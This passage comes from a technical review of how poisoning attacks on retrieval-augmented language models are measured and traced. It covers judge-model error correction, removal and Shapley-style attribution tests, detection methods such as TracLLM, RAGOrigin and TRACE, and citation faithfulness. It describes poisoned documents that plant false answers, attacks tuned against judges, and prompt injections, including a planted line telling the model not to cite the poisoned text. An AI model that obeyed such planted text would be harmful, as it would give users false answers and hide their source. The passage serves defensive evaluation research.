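| HotpotQA, one | matching | 60 | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| HotpotQA, one | judge | 35 (9) | 34 (13) | 61 (10) | 11 (10) |
| NQ, one | matching | 64 | 42 | 70 | 46 |
| NQ, one | judge | 42 (11) | 20 (13) | 55 (13) | 7 (11) |
| HotpotQA, five | matching | 96 | 91 | 94 | 32 |
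| HotpotQA, five | judge | 77 (10) | 58 (17) | 76 (19) | 9 (6) |
| NQ, five | matching | 92 | 82 | 92 | 14 |
| NQ, five | judge | 59 (25) | 47 (13) | 65 (29) | 2 (9) |

On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, matching shows no benefit from TrustRAG, with a score of 60 with or without it. Under the judge, TrustRAG cuts endorsements from 35 to 11. On NQ, KeywordAgg has a lower score than TrustRAG under matching (42 to 46) but a higher one under the judge (20 to 7). Uncertain labels can't explain either result. Even if every uncertain TrustRAG answer were an endorsement and no uncertain answer in the comparison group were, TrustRAG would still have the lower count, by 21 to 35 on HotpotQA and 18 to 20 on NQ.

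Although the totals tied at 60, matching showed that TrustRAG removed the target from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers. They confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions, where the undefended answer endorsed the target and the defended one didn't. They confirmed only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14, the defended answer mentioned the attacker's claim while questioning or rejecting it. This is consistent with the length of TrustRAG's answers, which had a median of about 170 words on a separate set of clean questions.

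The manual review found a net benefit of 10 questions, while the judge found 24. The review covered only the 40 questions on which the string label changed. On another 40, the target appeared both with and without the defence, and some of the defended answers may have mentioned it only to reject it. Disagreements between the judge and the reviewers could account for the rest of the gap.

The judge may undercount successful attacks on the undefended system. String matching found the target in 60 HotpotQA answers, but the judge labelled only 44 answers as endorsed or uncertain, so it must have labelled at least 16 answers containing the target "no". Some of these could be false matches. But the researchers read 20 of the 60 cases, because TrustRAG had removed the target in them, and at least 16 of the undefended answers (80%) were real endorsements. The judge counted at most 35 of the 60 (58%)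 as endorsements. The 20 aren't a random sample of the 60, so the comparison only suggests that the judge misses successes.

Matching also understated the harm done by the caution instruction. On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, the instruction raised the number of successful attacks by 12 when measured by matching and by 26 when measured by the judge model.

Both scorers need the full response. An early version of the test system saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's final response, and matching found the target in 23 HotpotQA answers with one poisoned passage and 26 with five. After Dahal and Xiong recovered the full responses, the counts rose to 60 and 91. A judge could not have corrected this, because its prompt would have lacked the same text.

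Even with fewer endorsements, the remaining answers may not be useful. On 147 of 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge could not decide whether TrustRAG's answer was correct, compared with 80 for the undefended system. Dahal and Xiong draw no conclusion about how TrustRAG affects answer quality.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge errs in each direction, they can estimate the true success rate from the observed one. The earlier formula for the rate measured by string matching also applies to a judge, with sensitivity in place of 1 − m and 1 − specificity in place of f. Solving it for the true rate gives the correction:

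true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published the estimator in 1978 for medical screening, where an imperfect test distorts estimates of how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator.

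In Lu and colleagues' HotpotQA sample, the judge had a sensitivity of 73/75 = 0.973 and a specificity of 20/25 = 0.80. Their attack had a judged success rate of 80% on HotpotQA with one of the generators. The corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.973 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.60 / 0.773, or 78%. The correction makes little difference here, but it matters much more when attacks rarely succeed, as the next table shows for the same judge.

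| True success rate | Rate the judge would report on average |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 75% | 78% |
| 90% | 90% |

The judge counts one in five failed attacks as successes, so a defence that stopped every attack would still appear to let through 20%. If 5 of every 100 attacks succeed, the judge reports those 5 along with 19 of the 95 failures, and about four in five of its reported successes are false. Lee and colleagues show that a judge overestimates the success rate when the true rate is below a threshold set by its two error rates, and underestimates it above that threshold. For this judge, the threshold is 88%.

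The correction depends on the estimate of specificity, which is imprecise when it comes from only 25 failed attacks. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for 20 out of 25 runs from 61% to 91%. If the judge reports a success rate of 25% for a defended system, the corrected rate is about 6% with a specificity of 80% and 18% with a specificity of 91%. With 61%, the formula gives a negative number, which researchers would report as zero. They therefore can't tell whether the defence stops every attack or lets through nearly a fifth. Uncertainty about specificity matters much less at an observed rate of 80%, where the same range gives corrected rates from 70% to 80%.

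Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines the sources of uncertainty. Write p for the observed rate, n for the number of trials the judge scored and T for the corrected rate. Let S and m₁ be the sensitivity and the number of human-labelled successes behind it, and let K and m₀ be the specificity and the number of labelled failures. The approximate variance of T is:

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − T)² × K(1 − K)/m₀ + T² × S(1 − S)/m₁ ] / (S + K − 1)²

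When T is small, the last term in the numerator is close to zero and the specificity term keeps nearly its full weight. With 100 trials, an observed rate of 25% and the HotpotQA error rates, the 95% margin is about 22 points either way, and three quarters of the variance comes from the specificity term. Scoring 1,000 trials instead of 100 would reduce the margin only to 19 points. Labelling 250 failures instead of 25 would reduce it to 13, and doing both would reduce it to 7. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten successful and ten failed attacks, then labelling more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty, which is the failed attacks when a defence works.

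A simpler correction multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce harmful content), corrects published rates this way. This method requires people to read only the answers the judge accepted, but it ignores successes the judge missed. Precision also depends on how often attacks succeed. The HotpotQA judge had a precision of 73/78, or 94%, where most attacks worked. At a true success rate of 5%, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a precision of about 20%. Researchers who adjust a defended system's rate with a precision measured on an undefended one will therefore overstate the remaining risk.

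### Comparing systems and attacks

Most papers report attack success rates to show that one attack or defence is better than another. If the judge made errors at the same rates everywhere, these comparisons would be more reliable than the absolute figures, because the errors would shrink every difference by the same factor and leave the order unchanged. With the HotpotQA error rates, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 7.7.

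Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this condition often fails. In one of their examples, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. But it accepts 76% of successes and 16% of failures for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second, so the expected reported rates are 46% and 60%. The judge's accuracy alone would not reveal this difference. They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack. They studied jailbreaks, but the same algebra applies to poisoned documents.

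The correction has the same problem when a judge's error rates are measured once and applied to every system in a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on exam questions answered by two models, measuring the judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. On mathematics questions, one judge scored 0.64 for the first model's answers and 0.67 for the second's. On biology questions, it scored 0.18 and 0.53. In one biology comparison, correcting both models with shared error rates produced a confident result in the wrong direction. In simulations with a weak judge and a large gap between models, the corrected rates were further from the truth than the raw rates. The correction divides by the quality score, so a mismatch in error rates has a larger effect when the judge is worse.

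A study of RAG defences should therefore have people label answers from each system, including the defended ones. A judge's false positives on five-word answers are weak evidence of how it will read a long discussion of conflicting sources. Fiedler found a different estimator more stable. It starts with the success rate that people found in a labelled sample of one system's answers, then adds the judge's rate on the remaining answers minus its rate on that sample. This requires labels for every system.

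Two attack success rates may measure different things even if the judge is perfect. Chouldechova and colleagues treat measuring the same thing as a separate condition for comparing rates, which they call conceptual coherence. For example, Lu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both tested AuthChain, an earlier poisoning attack that supports its false answer with a chain of evidence and claims of authority. Both used NQ questions, one poisoned document per question and a Llama 3.1 generator with 8 billion parameters. One study indexed fewer than 130 clean passages and reported a success rate of 80%, while the other indexed about 2.7 million and reported 58%. The studies also used different retrievers, judges and rules for success, so we can't tell how much of the 22-point gap comes from the judging.

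Small samples also limit what a test can show. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls the diagnosis by Chouldechova and colleagues qualitative and works out how much evidence tests provide when successes are rare. Even if a faultless judge finds no successes in 100 trials, the true success rate could still be about 3%.

### Errors that validation can miss

The wording of the criterion can favour one attack. Zhao and colleagues tell their judge not to count an answer that attributes the false claim to a document without endorsing it, but normally to count one of the form "first thought to be A, later corrected to B" if B is the target. Their own attack plants documents in that form, and generators tend to repeat it. The first worked example in the judge's prompt is a real response to their attack, which says that according to "Document 1" a television season was initially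 listed with 23 episodes, but later records confirm 24. The example's verdict is ACCEPT, though a stricter reader could call the response a report of what Document 1 contains. The ruling seems reasonable, since a user would come away believing 24, but it helps other attacks less because they produce fewer such answers. A fair test would have people label these answers without knowing which attack produced them. Zhao and colleagues did finalise the prompt before using it to score all their reported results.

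Information about the experiment may also affect the judge's verdicts. Lu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues tell their judges that they are assessing a poisoning attack, which could make the judges more likely to find one. Dahal and Xiong hide the condition, which protects the comparison between defended and undefended answers. But a judge that sees only one answer can't apply the rule that the system must not have given the target before the attack. Researchers can hide the condition and still apply this rule if the judge labels each answer blind and they combine the labels afterwards.

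Even when a judge model agrees with human annotators, both can be wrong. Lu and colleagues' annotators worked from the same information as the judge, and the researchers say their check can't exclude shared errors. If the annotators and the judge both miss a subtle qualification in an answer, they still count as agreeing. Dahal and Xiong labelled the audit sample themselves, so their labels and the judge's instructions reflect the same understanding of endorsement. People outside the project might judge endorsement differently.

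A judge can also overrate attacks that were tuned with a similar judge. Some attacks generate many responses and keep the one a judge rates most harmful, or use a judge's score to improve the prompt. Both methods select false positives along with real successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels on jailbreak responses and compared them with several judges' verdicts. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance, though the sample was unusually hard because it contained only responses that another judge had already accepted.

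Poisoning attacks use similar loops. Lu and colleagues use the same DeepSeek model to write the documents, test them on a stand-in generator and judge the final answers, although the test is a string search. Zhao and colleagues have a local model check whether a stand-in generator asserts the target, and revise the document if it doesn't. Without these checks, their success rate on NQ fell from 82% to 72%. Much of the gain from the checks may be real, since they remove wording that leads to hedged answers. The judge reads the answer and not the document, which limits how directly an attacker can exploit its errors. Even so, the human review should compare tuned and untuned attacks, because an average over both could hide a higher false positive rate for the tuned ones.

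Uncertain labels can mislead readers when researchers drop them or count them without saying so. On NQ with five poisoned passages and no defence, Dahal and Xiong's judge labelled 59 answers as endorsing the target, 25 as uncertain and 16 as not endorsing it. The success rate is 59% if uncertain cases count as failures, 79% if they are left out and 84% if they count as successes. Leaving them out also changes which questions a comparison covers. One paired comparison between TrustRAG and the caution instruction used only the 65 questions on which both answers had definite labels. Uncertain answers are often hedged, so the discarded questions are probably not typical. Dahal and Xiong publish the uncertain counts, so readers can calculate the whole range.

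None of these remedies can show where a claim came from. A judge that reads only the answer can't tell case A of the bridge example from case E, in which the generator gives the wrong year even without the poisoned document. Lu and colleagues include the earlier answer in their prompt, which rules out some cases like E but doesn't identify the responsible document. Their collection held poisoned documents for all 100 questions, and their retrieval log records a hit when any of them is retrieved. Zhao and colleagues count a success only when the right document is among the five retrieved and the judge finds that the answer endorses its claim, but this doesn't establish that retrieving the document caused the endorsement.

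## Removing the document and generating again

Cases A and E of the bridge example read the same and differ only in what the generator would have written without the poisoned document. A removal test distinguishes them by deleting that document from the saved prompt and generating again with the same settings.

Researchers can also remove the document from the collection and run the retriever again, so another document takes its place. This measures the attack's effect on the whole system, whereas deleting the document only from the prompt tests whether the generator relied on that particular text.

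### The Aligned RAG controls

Dahal and Xiong make both comparisons in their test protocol, Aligned RAG Evaluation. They call a target answer "newly induced" if it appears with poisoned retrieval but not with clean retrieval. They then delete every poisoned passage from the prompt, keep the others in order and add no replacements. The table gives their counts for 100 questions per column, with five retrieved passages and an 8-billion-parameter Llama generator.

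| Answers containing the target | HotpotQA, one poisoned passage | HotpotQA, five | NQ, one | NQ, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With clean retrieval | 17 | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| With poisoned retrieval | 60 | 96 | 64 | 92 |
| Newly induced | 46 | 79 | 62 | 90 |
| Newly induced, and gone after removal | 45 | 74 | 60 | 87 |
| One poisoned passage enough alone | 57 of 60 | 96 of 96 | 60 of 64 | 91 of 92 |

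On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, 14 of the 60 targets also appeared with clean retrieval, so the attack could have caused at most 46. Of those, 45 disappeared when the document was removed. On NQ, the same correction excludes only two answers. A researcher who skipped the clean run would not know which of the two rates needed the larger correction.

The generator still produces a few of the newly induced targets after removal. On HotpotQA with five poisoned passages, those passages filled all five places in every prompt, so deleting them left the generator with no documents. It still produced the target for 5 of the 79 questions, though it had not done so with clean documents. The attack may have worked in these cases by displacing documents that would have corrected the generator, but the removal test does not attribute these answers to the attack.

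A single poisoned passage also displaces a clean one from the prompt. In the HotpotQA runs with one poisoned passage, the target appeared in 10 of 21 answers when the prompt still contained all the annotated supporting evidence, 31 of 57 when it contained part of it, and 19 of 22 when it contained none. Displacement may not explain the whole difference, because the retriever may also miss the evidence more often on harder questions.

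For the last row of the table, Dahal and Xiong kept one poisoned passage at a time and dropped the rest. This tests whether a passage is enough to produce the target, not whether the answer needed it. On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, 57 of the 60 targets passed this test, so at least 11 of the 14 that clean retrieval also produced passed. Larger and different generators gave similar results. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, one passage was enough in 54 of 57 cases with one poisoned passage and in all 95 with five. With a Mistral model, it was enough in at least 94% of cases in every setting.

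All these labels come from string matching. The judge model rated only 35 of the 100 answers behind the first column as definite endorsements of the target, so at least 10 of the 45 dependent answers did not receive that rating.

### Influence on the answer's probabilities

Comparing two finished answers shows only whether the answer changed. A document can make the target answer much more likely without changing the generator's answer. Researchers who can see the generator's probabilities measure such effects with leave-one-out influence, which compares the probabilities with and without one document.

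One version takes in all the possible answers. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and it averages these logarithms using the original probabilities as weights. With P(a) for the probability of answer a given all the documents, and P₋ᵢ(a) for its probability without document i:

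influence on the distribution = Σ P(a) × ln[P(a) / P₋ᵢ(a)]

The result is zero if removal changes nothing and positive otherwise. The other version looks only at the target answer t:

influence on the target = ln P(t) − ln P₋ᵢ(t)

This is positive if the document made the target more likely and negative if it made the target less likely. The table shows both for the bridge question, using invented probabilities.

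| Prompt | 1932 | 1936 | Other | Influence on the distribution | Influence on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | | |
| Without the poisoned document | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.53 | 2.64 |
| Without a clean document | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.19 |
| Without an unrelated document | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

For the poisoned document, the first measure is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.05) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.90) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.05) = 1.85 − 0.32 + 0 = 1.53. The second is ln(0.70/0.05) = 2.64. The clean document also scores above zero on the first measure, although it makes the attacker's year less likely. A ranking by divergence therefore identifies documents that affect the answer in either direction, and only the change in the target's probability shows which ones helped the attacker.

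Logarithms can make a trivial change in probability look large. If a document raises the target's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, its influence is ln(100) = 4.6, more than that of the poisoned document above, but the generator will almost never give the target. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the plain probabilities in its version of leave-one-out. The difference is 0.65 for the poisoned document in the table and about 0.01 for this one.

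Nobody can list every answer a generator might write, so researchers usually calculate the probability of the response it did write. They multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The result therefore depends on the response's wording. For example, removing a document may make "1936" less likely and "It opened in 1936" more likely, even if the generator's answer is still 1936.

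### Several documents that are each sufficient

Leave-one-out underestimates a document's influence when more than one document can produce the target. Suppose five poisoned documents all give the target answer, 1936, which has a probability of 0.98 with all five in the prompt, 0.97 with any four and 0.02 with none. Removing any one of them gives an influence of ln(0.98/0.97) = 0.01, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Removing all five together gives ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89.

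PoisonedRAG usually plants five documents per question, which creates this situation. For each NQ question, Wang and colleagues planted five poisoned documents in the collection and retrieved 50 documents. They then used each method to select the five retrieved documents that contributed most to the false answer. Only 24% of the documents selected by leave-one-out were poisoned, compared with about 10% expected from random selection.

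The remedies are to remove all the suspect documents together or to keep one at a time, as Dahal and Xiong did. Removing them together requires knowing which documents belong to the group. That is easy in an experiment, where the researcher planted them, but hard after a real attack. Keeping one at a time doesn't require this knowledge, but it misses documents that work only in combination.

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, are a compromise. If the documents are added to an empty prompt one at a time, each changes the target's probability by some amount when it is added. A document's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. With five sufficient documents, only the first one added changes the probability, so each has a value of one fifth.

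The next table compares the tests in four simplified situations. It assumes that the target's probability is always 0 or 1 and that no other document affects it. Each entry is the score for a poisoned document, except in the third column, where it is the score for the whole group. In the fourth column, the score is the target's probability when that document is alone in the prompt.

| Situation | Remove one | Remove all poisoned documents | Keep one alone | Shapley value |
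|---|---|---|---|---|
| One poisoned document is sufficient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five poisoned documents are each sufficient | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 |
| The target needs a poisoned and a clean document together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The generator gives the target without any document | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In case E, the last row, keeping only one document gives a false alarm, and an unrelated document would get the same score. A run with an empty prompt shows the mistake because the target already appears in the output. Wang and colleagues suggest the same check to find out how much of an answer comes from the generator's own knowledge.

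### Answers that need two documents

The third row of that table describes an attack in which the planted text is harmless by itself. Dahal and Xiong used a "split-knowledge" probe to test whether such attacks happen. For 311 HotpotQA questions, they planted a passage meant to lead to the target only when the generator combined it with a particular legitimate passage. They then generated answers with both passages in the prompt, only the legitimate one, only the planted one, and neither, leaving the background passages unchanged. A case is "strict" if the target appears in the answer generated with both passages and in none of the other three answers.

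The target appeared in 27 of the 311 answers, and 23 of those were newly induced. In 17 of the 27, the planted passage alone was enough to produce the target, so the attack had not worked as intended. Only 7 were strict, partly because the retriever returned both passages for just 149 questions. With a different retriever, 2 of 18 targets were strict. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, none of 18 were strict, though 14 could come from a planted passage alone.

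These small numbers show that the probe rarely worked, not that such attacks are rare or difficult. Wang and colleagues had more success when they planted both of the documents needed for the false answer. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, 75% of these attacks succeeded on NQ. Scoring each document alone found only 36% of the planted documents, while TracLLM found 91%.

### Averaging over many subsets

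Computing an exact Shapley value requires the target's probability for every possible subset of the documents. Five documents have 32 subsets, which is manageable, but 50 have about 10¹⁵. Researchers therefore estimate the average from a sample.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, published an early method of this kind for language models. It splits the context into sources, usually sentences, and works in four steps:

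1. Draw random subsets of the sources, with each source as likely to be in as out.
2. For each subset, calculate the probability p that the generator would produce the original response, and convert it to log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which have no upper or lower limit.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources are present, using a technique (LASSO) that sets most of the weights to zero.
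4. Take each source's weight as its score.

The zeros reflect the observation that a statement usually depends on only a few sources. They let the method use fewer runs than there are sources, such as 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring sources and measuring how far the log-probability of the response fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients and semantic similarity.

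Redundancy also weakens the signal from random subsets. If five documents are each sufficient, any one of them makes a difference only when the other four are absent, which happens in one random subset in 16. A sample of 32 subsets will contain about two of these, and the fitting step may well reduce such a small effect to zero.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to look for poisoned text, and report that the attacker's text had the highest score more than 95% of the time. It ranked first in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks, 85% of 22 algorithm-optimised attacks, and 90 of 91 successful attacks of a third type, which makes up two thirds of the cases. All of them were prompt injections. The result may not carry over to documents that simply state a false fact, because those have to compete with documents that state the true one.

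In one of the misses, the generator had refused to summarise an encyclopedia article about an American town, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a genuine sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The generator refused to discuss that sentence even without the attacker's text, so ContextCite probably identified the cause of the refusal correctly, although it failed to detect the planted text. Any study that scores attribution against a list of planted documents can count a correct attribution as a miss in this way, because a planted document may have had no effect on the output.

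TracLLM reduces the computation by searching in groups. To find the five most influential documents among 50, it first divides them into eight groups and scores each group as if it were one document. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, scores the halves and repeats this until every remaining group is a single document. It scores with three methods (leave-one-out, keeping a group alone and sampled Shapley values) and gives each document the highest of its three scores. Wang and colleagues also changed the Shapley average to use only the largest 20% of a document's credits, since in most orders a document is added too early or too late to make a difference.

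The next table shows the share of named documents that were poisoned in their PoisonedRAG tests, with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) as the generator. Five of the 50 retrieved documents could be poisoned, and every method named five.

| Method | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Seconds per NQ answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24% | 27% | 34% | 32.5 |
| One document alone | 87% | 77% | 75% | 1.8 |
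| Shapley, 10 random orders | 82% | 75% | 71% | 152.2 |
| ContextCite, 500 subsets | 83% | 74% | 74% | 179.5 |
| TracLLM | 89% | 80% | 78% | 144.2 |
| Asking the generator | 74% | 68% | 61% | 0.9 |

Keeping only one document at a time scores within three points of TracLLM on NQ and takes about an eightieth of the time. The method suits this setting because each PoisonedRAG document can usually produce the false answer by itself. The gap widens when the attacker plants fewer documents. With one planted per question, the five documents TracLLM flagged included the poisoned one 92% of the time, compared with 78% for the simpler method, averaged over the three datasets. Plain Shapley sampling matched TracLLM on NQ when it used twice as many random orders, taking 304 seconds per answer.

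Asking the generator to name its five most important documents needed the least computation, and it reached 88% on NQ when GPT-4o named them. But when Wang and colleagues added a line to the poisoned documents telling the model not to cite them, the figure fell to 50%. An attacker can influence which sources a model lists more easily than how its output changes when a source is removed.

In tests with three poisoned documents per question, deleting the five documents TracLLM named and generating the answer again reduced the attack success rate from 68% to 19% on HotpotQA and from 39% to 16% on MS MARCO. With no attack, the rates were 17% and 9%. These results are better evidence than the precision figures because they measure the effect of deletion on the answer and don't assume that every planted document affected it.

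### Tracing poisoned documents after or before the answer

Two other methods aim to find the attacker's text quickly. They use parts of the removal test, but their scores are weaker evidence that a document caused the answer.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) proposes RAGOrigin, which starts when a user reports a wrong answer. It ranks the whole collection by similarity to the question and takes the texts in batches of five. For each batch, the generator answers the question from those five texts alone, and a judge model checks whether the wrong answer comes back. The search stops when half the batches tested have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. If the first batch reproduces it and the second doesn't, the search stops with ten candidates. Searching past the texts that reached the prompt matters for cleanup, because a poisoned text in sixth place would move up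 into the prompt as soon as someone deleted the first.

Each candidate then gets three scores: its similarity to the question, how well a small open model can predict the question from the text, and the probability that model assigns to the wrong answer when given only this text. RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale, averages them and splits the candidates into two clusters, treating the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned.

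Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on nine attacks, using 100 successful cases of each attack on every dataset. It classified 97% to 100% of the candidate texts correctly on NQ and HotpotQA. In the same tests on NQ, ContextCite classified 64% to 76% correctly. Deleting the texts RAGOrigin flagged cut attack success rates from at least 69% to at most 1% on all five datasets. Tracing an answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs and cost at most $0.0004.

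The method is this accurate partly because the poisoned texts are easy to recognise. Two of the three scores measure only how well a text fits the question, and a relevant clean document fits it too. The third uses a version of keeping one document alone, but with a different model from the one that gave the answer. Replacing that model with one of only half a billion parameters hardly changed the results. An operator can therefore use a small model, but the result also suggests that the score depends more on the text's content than on how much a particular generator relied on it. The clustering also assumes that some candidates are clean. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the candidates to the five retrieved texts, the method missed 48% of the texts from one PoisonedRAG attack, probably because it had to put some of them in the clean cluster even when all five were poisoned.

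*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check called TRACE, which runs before the generator answers and removes no documents. For each retrieved document, TRACE calculates how strongly a tiny change to each token's internal representation would alter the probability of the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". It collects the most influential words and keeps those that recur in several documents. It then repeats the calculation with each of these words in place of that phrase, and raises an alarm if the same influential words again recur across documents.

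At a sensitive setting, TRACE detected over 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks with nearly every model tested, and at a strict setting it raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of clean questions. No single setting gave both results. At a balanced setting, it detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions, averaged over three models and three datasets. If 1% of an operator's questions were under attack, only about 6% of the alarms would be real. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a first screen. With a Llama model, TRACE took 1.2 seconds per question, while RAGForensics, an earlier method that asks a language model to pick out the poisoned texts, took 9 seconds. With a Qwen model, TRACE took about 9 seconds and RAGForensics took 17.

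TRACE responds to agreement between documents, including true ones, so its false alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 questions for which at least three clean passages supported the correct answer. It can't detect an attack that plants a single document, because one document creates no such agreement. Since TRACE runs before there is an answer, it also can't show what the answer depended on. However, the words it flags included part of the target in about 90% of attacks on NQ and MS MARCO and in over 70% on HotpotQA.

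### Errors in the test itself

Many generators choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same prompt can differ. Suppose a generator gives the target 70% of the time whether or not the poisoned document is present. If the first run produces the target, a single run without the document won't produce it 30% of the time, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the answer depended on the document. Wang and colleagues avoid this by always taking the most probable next token. A deployed system may not work that way, and then the researcher has to repeat both runs. At a true rate of 70%, the difference between the two observed rates has a 95% margin of about 28 points with 20 runs of each prompt, and about 13 points with 100.

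Deleting a document also shortens the prompt and moves everything after it forward. A generator that favours documents in certain positions may change its answer for that reason alone. Researchers can estimate this effect by deleting a clean, irrelevant document from the same place, or by replacing the poisoned document with neutral text of similar length. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention placeholders as an alternative to deletion, but a placeholder can still influence the answer because the generator reads it too.

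Many commercial services don't provide the probability of a given response. For these systems, TracLLM has a variant that compares the wording of the new and original answers using BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation. On GPT-4o-mini, with three injected instructions per document, this variant found 90% of the passages that contained these instructions. But word overlap has the same problems with paraphrases and rejected claims as string matching.

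The computation needed depends on how much the researcher wants to know. Removing all the planted passages together takes one extra run per question, while testing five retrieved documents one at a time takes five. TracLLM needed two to three minutes per answer on NQ and HotpotQA, so 1,000 answers would take around 40 hours. Wang and colleagues recommend the method for investigations after an attack, when speed matters less.

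Even a perfect removal test measures only whether an answer depends on a document, and an answer can depend on a document it contradicts. In case D of the bridge example, the generator mentions 1936 only to contradict it.

ContextCite can also score a single statement instead of the whole response. In case D, the poisoned document should get a high score for the remark about 1936 and a low one for the sentence that gives 1932. However, the method calculates each statement's probability given everything the generator has already written. If a response states the false year in its first sentence and repeats it in the last, the generator may have copied the year from its own first sentence, and the poisoned document will then get a low score for the last one.

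## Testing whether citations name the document that mattered

A removal test needs at least one extra run for every answer, whereas the model provides citations with the answer. If those citations reliably named the document that mattered, researchers could measure a poisoning attack just by reading them. Several experiments have tested this by changing the documents and tracking both the answer and its citations. They found that either can change without the other.

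### How a citation gets into an answer

Most generators write citation markers as ordinary text, along with the answer. A generator adds a marker such as "[2]" after it has written the sentence, so it can cite a document that matches the wording even if the content came from a different document or from training.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term post-rationalization for citing a document to support an answer the model already had. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany gives the answer it learned in training, then finds a document that says Berlin and cites it. The output is the same as if the model had taken the answer from the document. Some systems are designed to write the whole answer first and then search for supporting documents. Wallat and colleagues regard the citations these systems produce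 as unfaithful because the documents had no part in producing the answer.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the citation process inside a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They asked each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer, from one run into the other. After each copy, they measured how far it shifted the model's preference between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence.

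The activations with the most effect included those at the name shared by the document and the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The model seems to detect that the name appears in both, which makes a citation more likely. Its representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the components involved by 20%, the model added over 90% of the citations it had left out, with almost no change in the accuracy of its answers.

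They conclude that citing can run in parallel to answering. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since they didn't trace how the model produced its answers, and they studied one model, mostly with a single document per question. But the finding matters for poisoning because a poisoned document about a bridge will name the bridge, just as the question does. If a shared name is enough to prompt a citation, the generator may cite the document even when it doesn't give the attacker's date as its answer.

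### Correct citations and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. Wallat and colleagues call a correct citation faithful if the document was also among those retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. A citation can therefore be correct but unfaithful if the document supports the statement but did not influence it.

Correctness in this sense doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. In case A of the bridge example, the generator answers 1936 and cites the poisoned document that gives that year. The citation is correct and faithful, even though the answer is false. In case E the citation is correct but unfaithful, because the generator would have answered 1936 anyway. In cases B and C the cited document gives a different year from the answer, so the citation fails on correctness alone.

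Researchers usually check correctness with an entailment classifier or a judge model that compares the statement with the cited document. Faithfulness is harder to check because it concerns how the model arrived at the statement. Wallat and colleagues propose two tests for faithfulness. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the generator should either change its statement or arrive at it in another way. If someone adds irrelevant material to the prompt and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

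### Moving a citation with a few planted words

Wallat and colleagues used the second test in their experiment. They gave questions from NQ, each with five Wikipedia passages, to Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They followed Cohere's recommended prompt, under which the model first predicts which passages are relevant and then which it should cite. It then writes the answer without citations and writes it again with them.

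The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They appended it to a different document and ran the model again. The phrase adds no evidence by itself, so they assumed that a model citing the altered document for that phrase was matching words. They tried this with three kinds of document:

| Document that received the phrase | Questions | Model cited it for the phrase |
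|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| Document the model had predicted to be relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| Document the model had already cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

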